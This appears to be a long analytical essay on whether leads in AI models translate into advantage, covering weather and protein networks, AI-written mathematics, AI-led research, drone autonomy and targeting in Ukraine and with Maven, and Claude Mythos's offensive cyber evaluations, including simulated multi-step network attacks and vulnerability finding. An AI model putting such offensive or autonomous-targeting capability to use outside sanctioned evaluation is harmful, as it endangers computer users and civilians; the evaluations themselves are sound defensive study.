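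GraphCast's forecasts also become blurred after a few days because it was trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm will bring 20 mm of rain to one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that names one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 mm in both towns the other half, so its total squared error is either 0 or 800 and averages 400. A forecast of 10 mm for each town always gives 10² + 10² = 200. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though neither town will get 10 mm. To check whether blurring explained GraphCast's win, Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts as favourably as possible, and GraphCast still did better on 88% of the comparisons.

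ECMWF has run its own network, AIFS, as an official forecasting system since February 25, 2025. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, are frank about the faults of the version before it. It often predicted negative rainfall, and it forecast too much drizzle and too few downpours. Sometimes it predicted more convective rain, the kind that rising warm air produces, than rain of all kinds together. The new version ends with a step that turns any negative rainfall into zero and calculates

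convective rain = (a fraction between 0 and 1) × total rain

Because training included this step, the network no longer had to learn to output exactly zero on dry days, and its rain forecasts improved substantially.

In July 2025 ECMWF added a version of AIFS that produces 51 forecasts, to show the range of possible weather. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) says that AIFS matches or beats physics-based models on many quantities while using about a thousandth of the energy. But ECMWF still runs its physics program, which works on a finer grid. AIFS couldn't operate without it, because the physics program turns scattered measurements from satellites, balloons and weather stations into the complete picture of the atmosphere from which AIFS starts. The main training data for AIFS, a record called ERA5, also come from running such a program over decades of old measurements.

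| | AlphaFold 2 | GraphCast | AIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Known protein structures to 2018, plus its own predictions | ERA5, 1979–2017 | ERA5, 1979–2022, then ECMWF's daily analyses, 2016–2022 |
| Training hardware | 128 TPU v3 cores | 32 TPU v4 processors | Nvidia A100s, probably 64 |
| Training time | 11 days | 4 weeks | 3 days |
| Time for one prediction | About a minute for a chain of 384 amino acids | Under a minute for ten days | 2.5 minutes for ten days |

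AIFS took about 4,600 processor-hours to train, which would cost around $9,000 at $2 an hour. Experiments and failed versions cost more, but a national weather service or a good university can afford all of this.

### A target, an archive and a test

These networks could be small because other people had already done the expensive work. Public institutions had spent decades building a data archive for each problem. Both problems also have a target that a computer can score, such as the distance between an atom's predicted and real positions. Researchers in both fields could check their predictions regularly. Weather forecasters learn every day how accurate the previous day's forecast was, and structural biologists had CASP, a recurring blind test of protein structure predictions.

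A gap in the archive isn't always a serious problem. When ECMWF added the ocean surface to AIFS, it had suitable ocean records only from 1993 onwards, so it trained the model on 30 years of data instead of more than 40. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that the shorter record made a negligible difference.

Many sciences have nothing comparable. Nobody has a table of every protein's function, or a score for how well a predicted function matches the true one. A network to predict whether a drug will help patients would need data from thousands of finished trials that had measured the same things in the same way, and each new test of the network would take years. Materials science is somewhere in between. Generous and colleagues point to a list of nearly 400,000 new stable compounds that a network helped to find, which would have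 taken more than 150 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year. But researchers can calculate that a compound should be stable without knowing how to make it or whether it is useful.

A task-specific network is hard to train when nobody has specified what to look for, but a general model can still read papers, write programs, search databases and propose an explanation.

### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's early claims about mathematics were embarrassing. In October 2025 one of its managers wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who maintains the online list of these problems replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* notes that GPT-5 was still useful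 as a search tool.

The models have improved enormously since. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Answering a question that somebody has already solved is still easier than proving something new.

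On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems, although OpenAI left out results it considered less significant. OpenAI estimates that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

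The best check is a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (end of November 2026), about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. For these, someone still has to check that the statement in Lean matches the manuscript's claim. The other results depend on human readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

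OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a wrong sign, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says its own audit caught the mistake, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts. Infobae still counted only three withdrawals in late November. That is mildly encouraging, but few people have read most of the manuscripts, and mathematicians expect that understanding them all could take months or years. One journal editor found a manuscript on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have binned it, as a colleague recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

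The release came a month after OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on it, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

### An enzyme system that others had seen

A similar dispute followed Anthropic's first announcement in biology, on September 23, 2026. Its researchers had asked Claude to search a very large DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of the model ran for 21 hours and selected 20 candidates. One copy found a gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The gene sits beside a long row of repeated DNA, a pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists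 turned into a gene-editing tool.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues give a good reason to use a general model here. Ordinary search programs sort genes by features chosen in advance, so they miss oddities nobody expected. Human experts can notice such oddities, but they can't read 1.9 billion groups of proteins. Claude found the tandem repeats by looking directly at the DNA.

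Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. If all 950 copies of Claude ran for the full 21 hours, they worked for about 20,000 hours, or ten working years. On those figures, Claude needed far more working time than an expert would have, but finished within a day because the copies worked in parallel.

The importance of the finding is uncertain. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls the results early, and the company acknowledges that nobody yet knows what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called them "very interesting" but preliminary.

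It may not have been new either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group identified the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but hadn't published them. He had used Claude extensively and given it access to drafts of his thesis. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he also denies that the system resembles CRISPR at all.

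Mestre admits he cannot show that Anthropic used his work. He thinks it more likely that its scientists, several of them experts in the field, knew more beforehand and guided the search more closely than the announcement suggests. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. Readers can't tell from the published accounts who is right. Even by Anthropic's account, Claude only spotted a pattern, which people then had to test in a laboratory.

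Anthropic's results in protein design are closer to practical use, though the figures are again its own. Its Mythos Preview model designed proteins to attach to a chosen target, and 40% of them worked, compared with 3.7% of the human entries in an earlier contest, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. The contest was a separate event with many entrants of varying skill, so the tenfold difference probably overstates Claude's advantage. Protein designers also routinely use specialised networks to propose and screen shapes. A general model doing this work probably uses such networks as tools, in which case its success depends on both kinds of model.

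### What the leader can keep to itself

Most of these discoveries gave their owners little that others couldn't use. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code, and ECMWF trained AIFS with GraphCast's published method of gradually lengthening the practice forecasts. OpenAI released its manuscripts under an open-source licence. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a system comparable to Anthropic's enzymes but distinct from them. When several groups are that close, the first company to make a discovery gains prestige and perhaps a patent.

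A developer can keep more of its advantage by restricting the model. OpenAI hasn't released the model that wrote the manuscripts or published the prompts it used. Anthropic blocks protein design on Claude Fable 5 because the same skill could help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic is preparing a programme for vetted scientists. Blocking protein design for safety also lets Anthropic decide who may use the ability.

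Secret discoveries could matter much more than published ones. Generous and colleagues, two of whom work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, consider problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as detecting submarines or finding a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break widely used codes. They estimate that a small team of mathematicians might produce one promising idea about factoring in a year, for perhaps a million dollars, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars.

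At 30 cents an idea, a million dollars buys more than 3 million attempts. The agents would therefore be better value even if each attempt were only a millionth as likely to succeed as the human team. On this reasoning, the country with the most computing power has the advantage, and it would have strong reason to keep any success secret.

The calculation assumes that the attempts differ, but a million ideas from the same model may share the same blind spot. A fast method of factoring on ordinary computers may not exist at all. A new method of detecting submarines is also much more expensive to check than a factoring method, because somebody has to test it at sea. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but added that a rival would hide one.

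### AI research by AI

A company can keep an advance in AI research private more easily than a theorem, because it can use a better training method in its next model without telling anyone. If that model then does more of the research, the company's lead could become self-reinforcing, as proponents of a decisive advantage expect.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The company also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

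The two findings fit together. Suppose that AI takes over a share s of the working time in a project and does that part instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

With s at 26%, the factor is only 1.35, and doubling the pace would require a share of 50%. This isn't a strict limit, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and Anthropic's 26% may not be a share of working time. But no AI works instantly, and many experiments must wait for processors however quickly someone designs them.

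A speed-up of 1.35 would shorten a six-month doubling time to about four and a half months. A company four months ahead would then lead by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.6, which is far from decisive. But the automated share of tasks rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. If it reached 90%, the same formula would give a tenfold speed-up, so the last tasks that people still do will matter most.

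Some of those tasks may be difficult to hand over. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that a company could automate most of its programming and still need people to judge whether an answer is any good, which is harder to score than a prediction of a protein's shape or tomorrow's temperature.

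Rivals also get some of the benefit. Once Anthropic sells a model, other developers can use it for their own research within the company's limits, and open-weight models follow about six months later. Only Anthropic benefits from the work its models do before release and from any methods it keeps secret.

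## Military use: drones, targeting and planning

People who disagree about whether armies need large language models often have different tasks in mind. A drone closing on a truck has to locate its target many times a second, using a computer it can carry and often without a radio link. At 20 metres a second, it travels less than a metre between video frames, but 60 metres while a language model takes three seconds to reply. An officer planning next month's supply convoys can wait several minutes for a reply from a model in a data centre.

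| Task | How long it can wait | Where the model can run | Usual kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards a chosen vehicle | A fraction of a second | On the drone | Small vision network |
| Recognising an incoming drone by its sound | Seconds | Beside the microphone | Small sound network |
| Finding vehicles in recorded footage | Minutes to hours | Headquarters or data centre | Vision networks |
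| Sorting intercepted messages, drafting plans | Minutes to hours | Data centre | Language model |
| Writing software for the drones | Hours to days | Data centre | Large language model |

### How a small network guides a drone

Most drones at the front in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers about the software that can take over from these pilots. Her findings appeared in March 2025 in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington.)

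The pilot still flies the drone to the area and chooses the target. When the pilot flips a switch, the software takes over, finds the target again in each frame and corrects the drone's course towards it. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one program follows the target, another handles the flying, and a small neural network updates the target's outline as it moves. The network only has to locate the target in the picture, so it can run on a board that cost $50 to $100 in 2025.

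Jamming is the main reason to run targeting software on the drone itself. A jammer drowns out the radio signals between drone and pilot, and Russian units often place one on a valuable vehicle to protect the 200 to 300 metres around it. The pilot therefore loses contact just before impact. Software that locks on from a kilometre away does so outside the jammed area and needs no contact with the pilot afterwards. Hills and buildings also block radio signals, and the pilot's video can arrive two or three seconds late. In that time a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

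A model in a distant data centre would bring all these problems back, however capable it was. Another way around jamming is to steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable, as many pilots in Ukraine now do, according to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. The real alternative to a small network is often a human pilot with a cable, which needs no AI.

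### Hit rates in Ukraine

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These are the same finding, because if each drone succeeds with probability p, a unit needs an average of 1/p drones per hit. That is 5 to 10 drones at the lower rates and about 1.3 at the higher ones.

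The figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell the equipment, and not from a trial that compared similar missions with and without the software. If the 70–80% counts only drones that got close enough to lock on, it leaves out those that crashed or lost their signal on the way. The software will usually get a drone to a tank, but can't be relied on to hit its thinnest armour.

The benefit depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30–50% of the time without the guidance module. Suppose a drone costs $500 and the module $300, the price Steckler gives for The Fourth Law's modules in 2026. The cost per hit is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Without the module, an ordinary pilot who succeeds 15% of the time spends $3,333 per hit, and a skilled one who succeeds 40% of the time spends $1,250. With the module and a 75%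 success rate, either pilot spends $1,067. On these assumptions, the module saves an expert only about 15%, but it lets a beginner hit more often than an expert without it. Soldiers can learn to use such drones in half an hour to a day, which may matter more than the hit rate to a country short of soldiers.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such software, about half a percent of the roughly 2 million drones it built that year.

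### Small models and fresh data

Ukrainian developers chose small models partly because they fit on cheap chips and partly because they were quick to retrain. Avengers, a defence ministry team, found that several small networks, each trained on footage from one kind of drone or satellite, were much more accurate than one comprehensive model.

The team also found that a specialised network can quickly become useless. It trained its first networks in 2022 on video from fixed roadside cameras, which showed Russian columns driving through northern Ukraine. When the Russians withdrew and the fighting moved elsewhere, those cameras had little left to film. The team then built a large labelled collection of battlefield images. A drone manufacturer can now request footage that matches its drones' flying height and camera type, and train a network on it without taking the data away.

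Zvook is a network of microphones that listens for drones and cruise missiles. Each station costs about $500 and sends a warning within about 12 seconds. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the developers need about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the system, and then they update every station remotely. A larger model might learn from fewer recordings, but the developers would still have to wait until the new drone was in use to record it.

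Ukraine can also trade its data for help, so the data strengthen its partners as well as Ukraine. In May 2026, Ukraine's then defence minister met the head of Palantir, the American data-analysis company. The minister said afterwards that partners can train their models on real data from a modern war while Ukraine gets new systems sooner, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

Newer systems do more without a pilot. A weapons expert at the publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine could send hundreds of Hornet drones towards an area over 100 miles away, where their software would find and attack military vehicles (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The developers trained the software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

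Progress on ground robots started later. In March 2025, CSIS described autonomous navigation for them as largely unexplored by Ukrainian companies. By October 2026, a Ukrainian regiment had sent a robot on a 19 km autonomous supply run, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). One successful trip doesn't show how reliable such trips are. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first quarter of 2026, but The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* warns against confusing "unmanned" with "autonomous".

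Russia may have gone furthest in making drones autonomous. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from April 2026, concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, and the drones appeared to choose their own targets. This evidence is hard to reconcile with Steckler's claim, made four months after the CSIS report, that every unmanned system still needed at least one human pilot.

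If CSIS is right, a country with no frontier language model already lets software small enough to run on a drone decide to attack without a human. But the V2U drone has caused civilian casualties. Finding a vehicle is much easier than deciding whether to attack it. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and doesn't understand the situation as an operator would.

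### When general models will fit on a drone

A small vision network can confuse a burnt-out tank with a working one, or a civilian truck with a military one. Steckler adds that the best object detectors for small computers do roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions, and that both armies use inflatable tanks and fake bunkers to fool the detectors. A model with more general knowledge might make fewer of these mistakes.

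Researchers at GovAI, which studies AI policy, examined this possibility in November 2026 in GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*. They found that small, narrow models respond quickly but can't handle many of the complex decisions on a battlefield. Larger general-purpose models can weigh the context, but nobody has yet shown that they do so reliably in changing conditions, and they are too slow for many of a drone's tasks. Neither kind matches a human pilot. (Steckler is a research scholar at GovAI, so his agreement isn't independent confirmation.)

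A language model is slow because it must read all its active parameters from memory to write each token. If a small model takes up 4 GB, a board that reads 100 GB a second can write at most 25 tokens a second. A 50-token answer then takes at least two seconds, during which the drone flies 40 metres. A developer can save time by limiting the answer to a word or two, but the model must still process the image first.

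Power also limits what a drone can run on board. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) compares boards that draw 5 to 25 watts with data-centre processors that draw 300 to 380 watts or more. A good half-kilogram drone battery stores about 100 watt-hours. A 350-watt processor would drain it in 17 minutes, even if the motors used nothing.

GovAI estimates that, if current efficiency trends hold, it will take at least one to three years for systems as capable as today's frontier models to fit on most drones. This is consistent with the lag of up to a year for models that run on a gaming card. But the estimate covers only when a drone could physically carry such a model, not when the model would be fast or reliable enough to fight with. By then, the models in data centres will have improved too.

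Small models can fail or run slowly on a drone's own hardware. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) compares small models on a set of questions about drone missions. Models built for structured decisions mostly beat models that write out an answer, and the best got 77.65% right. But three of the four decision models failed to answer any questions on the drone's board, each for a different reason. A model file that did run there was 12 to 17 times slower than on a Mac and gave different answers to some questions.

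GovAI therefore expects armies to use a mixture of models. The most capable ones will probably run on outside computers or on a few large, expensive aircraft, while cheap drones use narrower ones. Armies may accept less reliable autonomy for jobs such as carrying supplies, or in places with no civilians or friendly troops. In the meantime, GovAI advises the American military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots.

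### Jetson chips and Chinese models

The United States does have an advantage in hardware. Nvidia's Jetsons are the most widely used chips for drones, but China and Russia use them too. Steckler reports that Russia buys them through grey-market suppliers. Jetsons are also easier to replace with rival chips than data-centre processors are, because a drone needs the chip that performs best within its weight and power limits, not the fastest one available. GovAI notes that several competitors claim better efficiency or lower prices.

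The American lead in language models may give the United States no advantage in drones. The leading companies keep their weights private, so a drone manufacturer can't fine-tune the models on military data. The companies have put little effort into making the models run outside data centres. They may also refuse to allow the models on combat drones, because an enemy might recover the weights from a crashed drone. Their safeguards also make it harder for drone developers to use the models to write code for autonomous weapons.

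Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, but the best ones are Chinese. GovAI warns that the American military might have to choose between Chinese models and worse American ones. It suggests that frontier companies give vetted defence firms access to less restricted coding tools, and build compact models for the military to buy. It acknowledges valid safety concerns about speeding up autonomous weapons, and asks the companies to weigh these against the danger of falling behind.

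America's lead in large models would therefore improve its drones only if its companies agreed to shrink their models for military use, or if drone developers could use the large models to build small ones.

### The Pentagon's strategy and Maven

The American government has bet on large models anyway. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises his plans, which include seven "Pace-Setting Projects", more computing power, and orders to open up the military's data. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, also planned to put commercial language models such as xAI's Grok on its classified networks, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military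 Power* (2026).

The Department of War's strategy (2026) lists two decades of operational data that "no other military can replicate" among America's advantages. This may be true, but much of that data comes from wars against enemies with little ability to jam signals. The military requirements behind the X2, an older drone from the American company Skydio, also assumed conditions like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Russian jammers in Ukraine cut the drone's communications. Skydio's staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a replacement.

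The best public evidence on language models in war concerns the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding and selecting targets. Maven began in 2017 and for years relied mainly on vision networks that searched images for vehicles and buildings. It has since added frontier language models. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that vision networks raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude, which simplified the operators' work, raised it to 5,000.

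By this account, the older, narrower technology brought a tenfold gain, and the language model brought a further fivefold gain. These figures come from one official and count targets processed, not targets hit. In the 2026 air campaign against Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The vision networks alone could have supplied enough targets for an average day. Claude may have helped on the busiest days, or let staff discard more poor targets, but the published numbers don't show that it increased the number of strikes.

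Processing targets faster also means more mistakes to catch. If 1% of proposed targets are wrong, a staff that processes 1,000 a day must catch 10 errors. At 5,000 a day, the same staff must catch 50, with a fifth of the time for each target.

Steckler concludes that the faster bombing of Iran didn't bring strategic success, and compares it with Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a poor measure of progress. Claude was reportedly also used in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but its role is unclear.

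The case for language models is stronger in work that consists of text. The Ukrainian system Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, picks out names and places, and puts them on a map. Its founder estimates that it removes 99% of the human labour. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, a 2024 survey, describes a team that used a language model to summarise mission reports for commanders, a job that otherwise took several people weeks. Even for text, the largest model isn't always necessary. The survey also describes a US Air Force prototype that drafted flight-test plans and reports using a search tool and open models of 7 to 40 billion parameters.

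Planning is harder to judge. After a series of war games, Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds concluded that language models couldn't reason strategically and were useful only in a narrow, clearly defined role (*In War and Society, Large Language Models*, 2024). Models have improved a lot since then, so the conclusion about strategic reasoning may be out of date.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

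An army that relies on a company's model also depends on the company. Anthropic was the first AI company to put frontier models on classified American government networks, and in July 2025 it signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but Anthropic refused and the talks broke down. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued, according to the national-security outlet The Cipher Brief.

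Each side had reason to worry about the other's power. The government didn't want a private company to decide what its forces could do, and the company faced a penalty for terms it had set for its own product. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists several ways a supplier can limit a military customer, intentionally or not. It can build refusals into the model, change the model's behaviour in an update, or withdraw the service.

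Wei and Shu propose that armed forces own the software around the models. It would assign each task to a model, record what the model did and require a human to approve any consequential action. If one supplier left, another's model could replace it. Wei and Shu describe this design but do not test it. Software that works with every model may make poor use of the best model's particular strengths. The military would also need a second supplier with a good enough model, which is currently likely because the leading companies are not far apart.

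Open-weight models would give an army more independence. But Congress has banned the Pentagon from using DeepSeek, and American open-weight models are further behind the leading models. China's armed forces face fewer such constraints. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, they already use DeepSeek to modernise their healthcare.

A company can't remotely switch off a vision network that runs aboard a Ukrainian drone, but the drone's makers depend on parts suppliers, and China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine. Steckler warns that the United States couldn't mass-produce autonomous drones without Chinese components, because alternatives don't yet exist.

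### Integration, data and production

The Cipher Brief calls America's lead of a few months over Chinese models "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb a new technology. If one country gets a model six months before its rival but takes four years to put it into service, while the rival takes three, the rival's forces will have it six months sooner.

The American record partly supports this view. In 2023 the Pentagon's Replicator programme set out to deliver several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025, but it had delivered only hundreds by then. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Officials involved in the programme blamed Pentagon procurement rather than the quality of its AI.

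Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, saw another case himself. The Army spent over a decade trying to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Units began leaving the Shadows at home because they had better drones, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025. It also named his squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the programme.

Data are also a problem. In 2024 the manager of the Army's main AI project said its data were scattered and unlabelled, and the Navy was keeping only a tiny share of what its warships' sensors recorded. According to a report discussed in RUSI's *UK Defence*, Britain and NATO could run critically short of drones, parts and raw materials in a major war unless they build more factories.

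Supporters of large models can reply that a better model would help with all of this, since it could label images, write the code that connects systems, and help design cheaper parts. Some of these gains are very likely. Ukraine needed volunteers to label its footage, and a large model could now do much of that work. Fitting one company's guidance kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, and a good programming assistant might shorten that.

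Large language models will probably help least with the steps that cause the longest delays. A model can't label footage of a vehicle the enemy hasn't used yet, or overcome a general's reluctance to give up helicopters. It can design a motor, but a factory still has to make a million of them. A rival can also get much of the same help from open-weight models.

Stronger models could still change the balance if they did work that small ones can't, such as telling friend from foe without a pilot. An army would then have good reason to want the best model available, provided it could run the model close enough to the fighting.

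War also changes how fast armies adopt technology. Ukrainian commanders first dismissed FPV drones as too primitive, then accepted them when the alternative was losing ground. Steckler expects that a total war against an equal opponent would remove most of the American military's obstacles to adoption, but not the shortage of parts or the years it takes to retrain and reorganise a force. A government that counted on its better models to make up for a late start might see the fighting end before its factories caught up.

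## Cyber operations: the dispute over Claude Mythos

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can use it against thousands of computers the same day, without manufacturing anything. A lead in language models could therefore turn into power much faster through cyberattacks than through drones. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at such attacks to release to the public. Within two days, a start-up named AISLE replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis.

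The two sides were partly discussing different tasks. Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw in the code. An attacker must then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take over the computer, for example, while a defender must write a patch to repair the code and get people to install it.

### Anthropic's announcement

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic credits these results to the model's general skill at programming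 and reasoning, which would make Mythos a clear case of a general model doing specialist work.

Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, and feared that some would be less careful about who used them. It therefore offered Mythos first to defenders, through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. It hoped to give defenders "a durable advantage", and said that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

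In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for restricting the model. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. Restricting Mythos protects very little if older models can do most of what it does.

### A simulated attack on a company

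In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on the simulated 32-step network attack that the best open-weight models later completed only partway. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system.

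The AI Security Institute then received a newer version of the same model. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, this version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts, two equally good models would show a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time by chance. The industrial simulation adds some evidence that the newer version is better, since no other model had finished it.

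The public argument also arose partly because there were two versions of Mythos. Reports such as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* compared GPT-5.5 with the early version, while Glasswing partners had the stronger one. On Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, which mostly measure exploit writing, the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore probably around four months, but it could have been close to zero.

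These simulations are easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model started inside the network and faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access, but couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against better-defended ones.

### Finding a flaw in a single function

Fort describes AISLE's experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He is the company's founder and chief scientist. AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs flaws using whichever models suit each step, so it gains if customers believe that the system matters more than the model.

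One of Fort's tests used Anthropic's most prominent example, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that gives an attacker complete control of a machine. He gave eight models only the function that contained the flaw. He told them that it handled login details arriving over a network, and that the sender controlled one of the lengths it used. Each model had one reply and could not use tools or run the code. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

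The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it required working out what happens when certain numbers grow too large for the computer to compare correctly. Fort often added hints about what to consider. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole problem. Qwen3 32B, which had described the FreeBSD flaw well, classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

AISLE first ran another test in May 2025, long before Anthropic announced Mythos. It used a short piece of Java that looks dangerous but is harmless. Several small models correctly classified it as safe, as did Claude Opus 4.6, but many larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrongly flagged it as dangerous.

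After AISLE published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran the repaired code through its models, usually three times each.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Judged the repaired code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Judged the harmless Java safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 | A+ | No |
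| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− | Yes |
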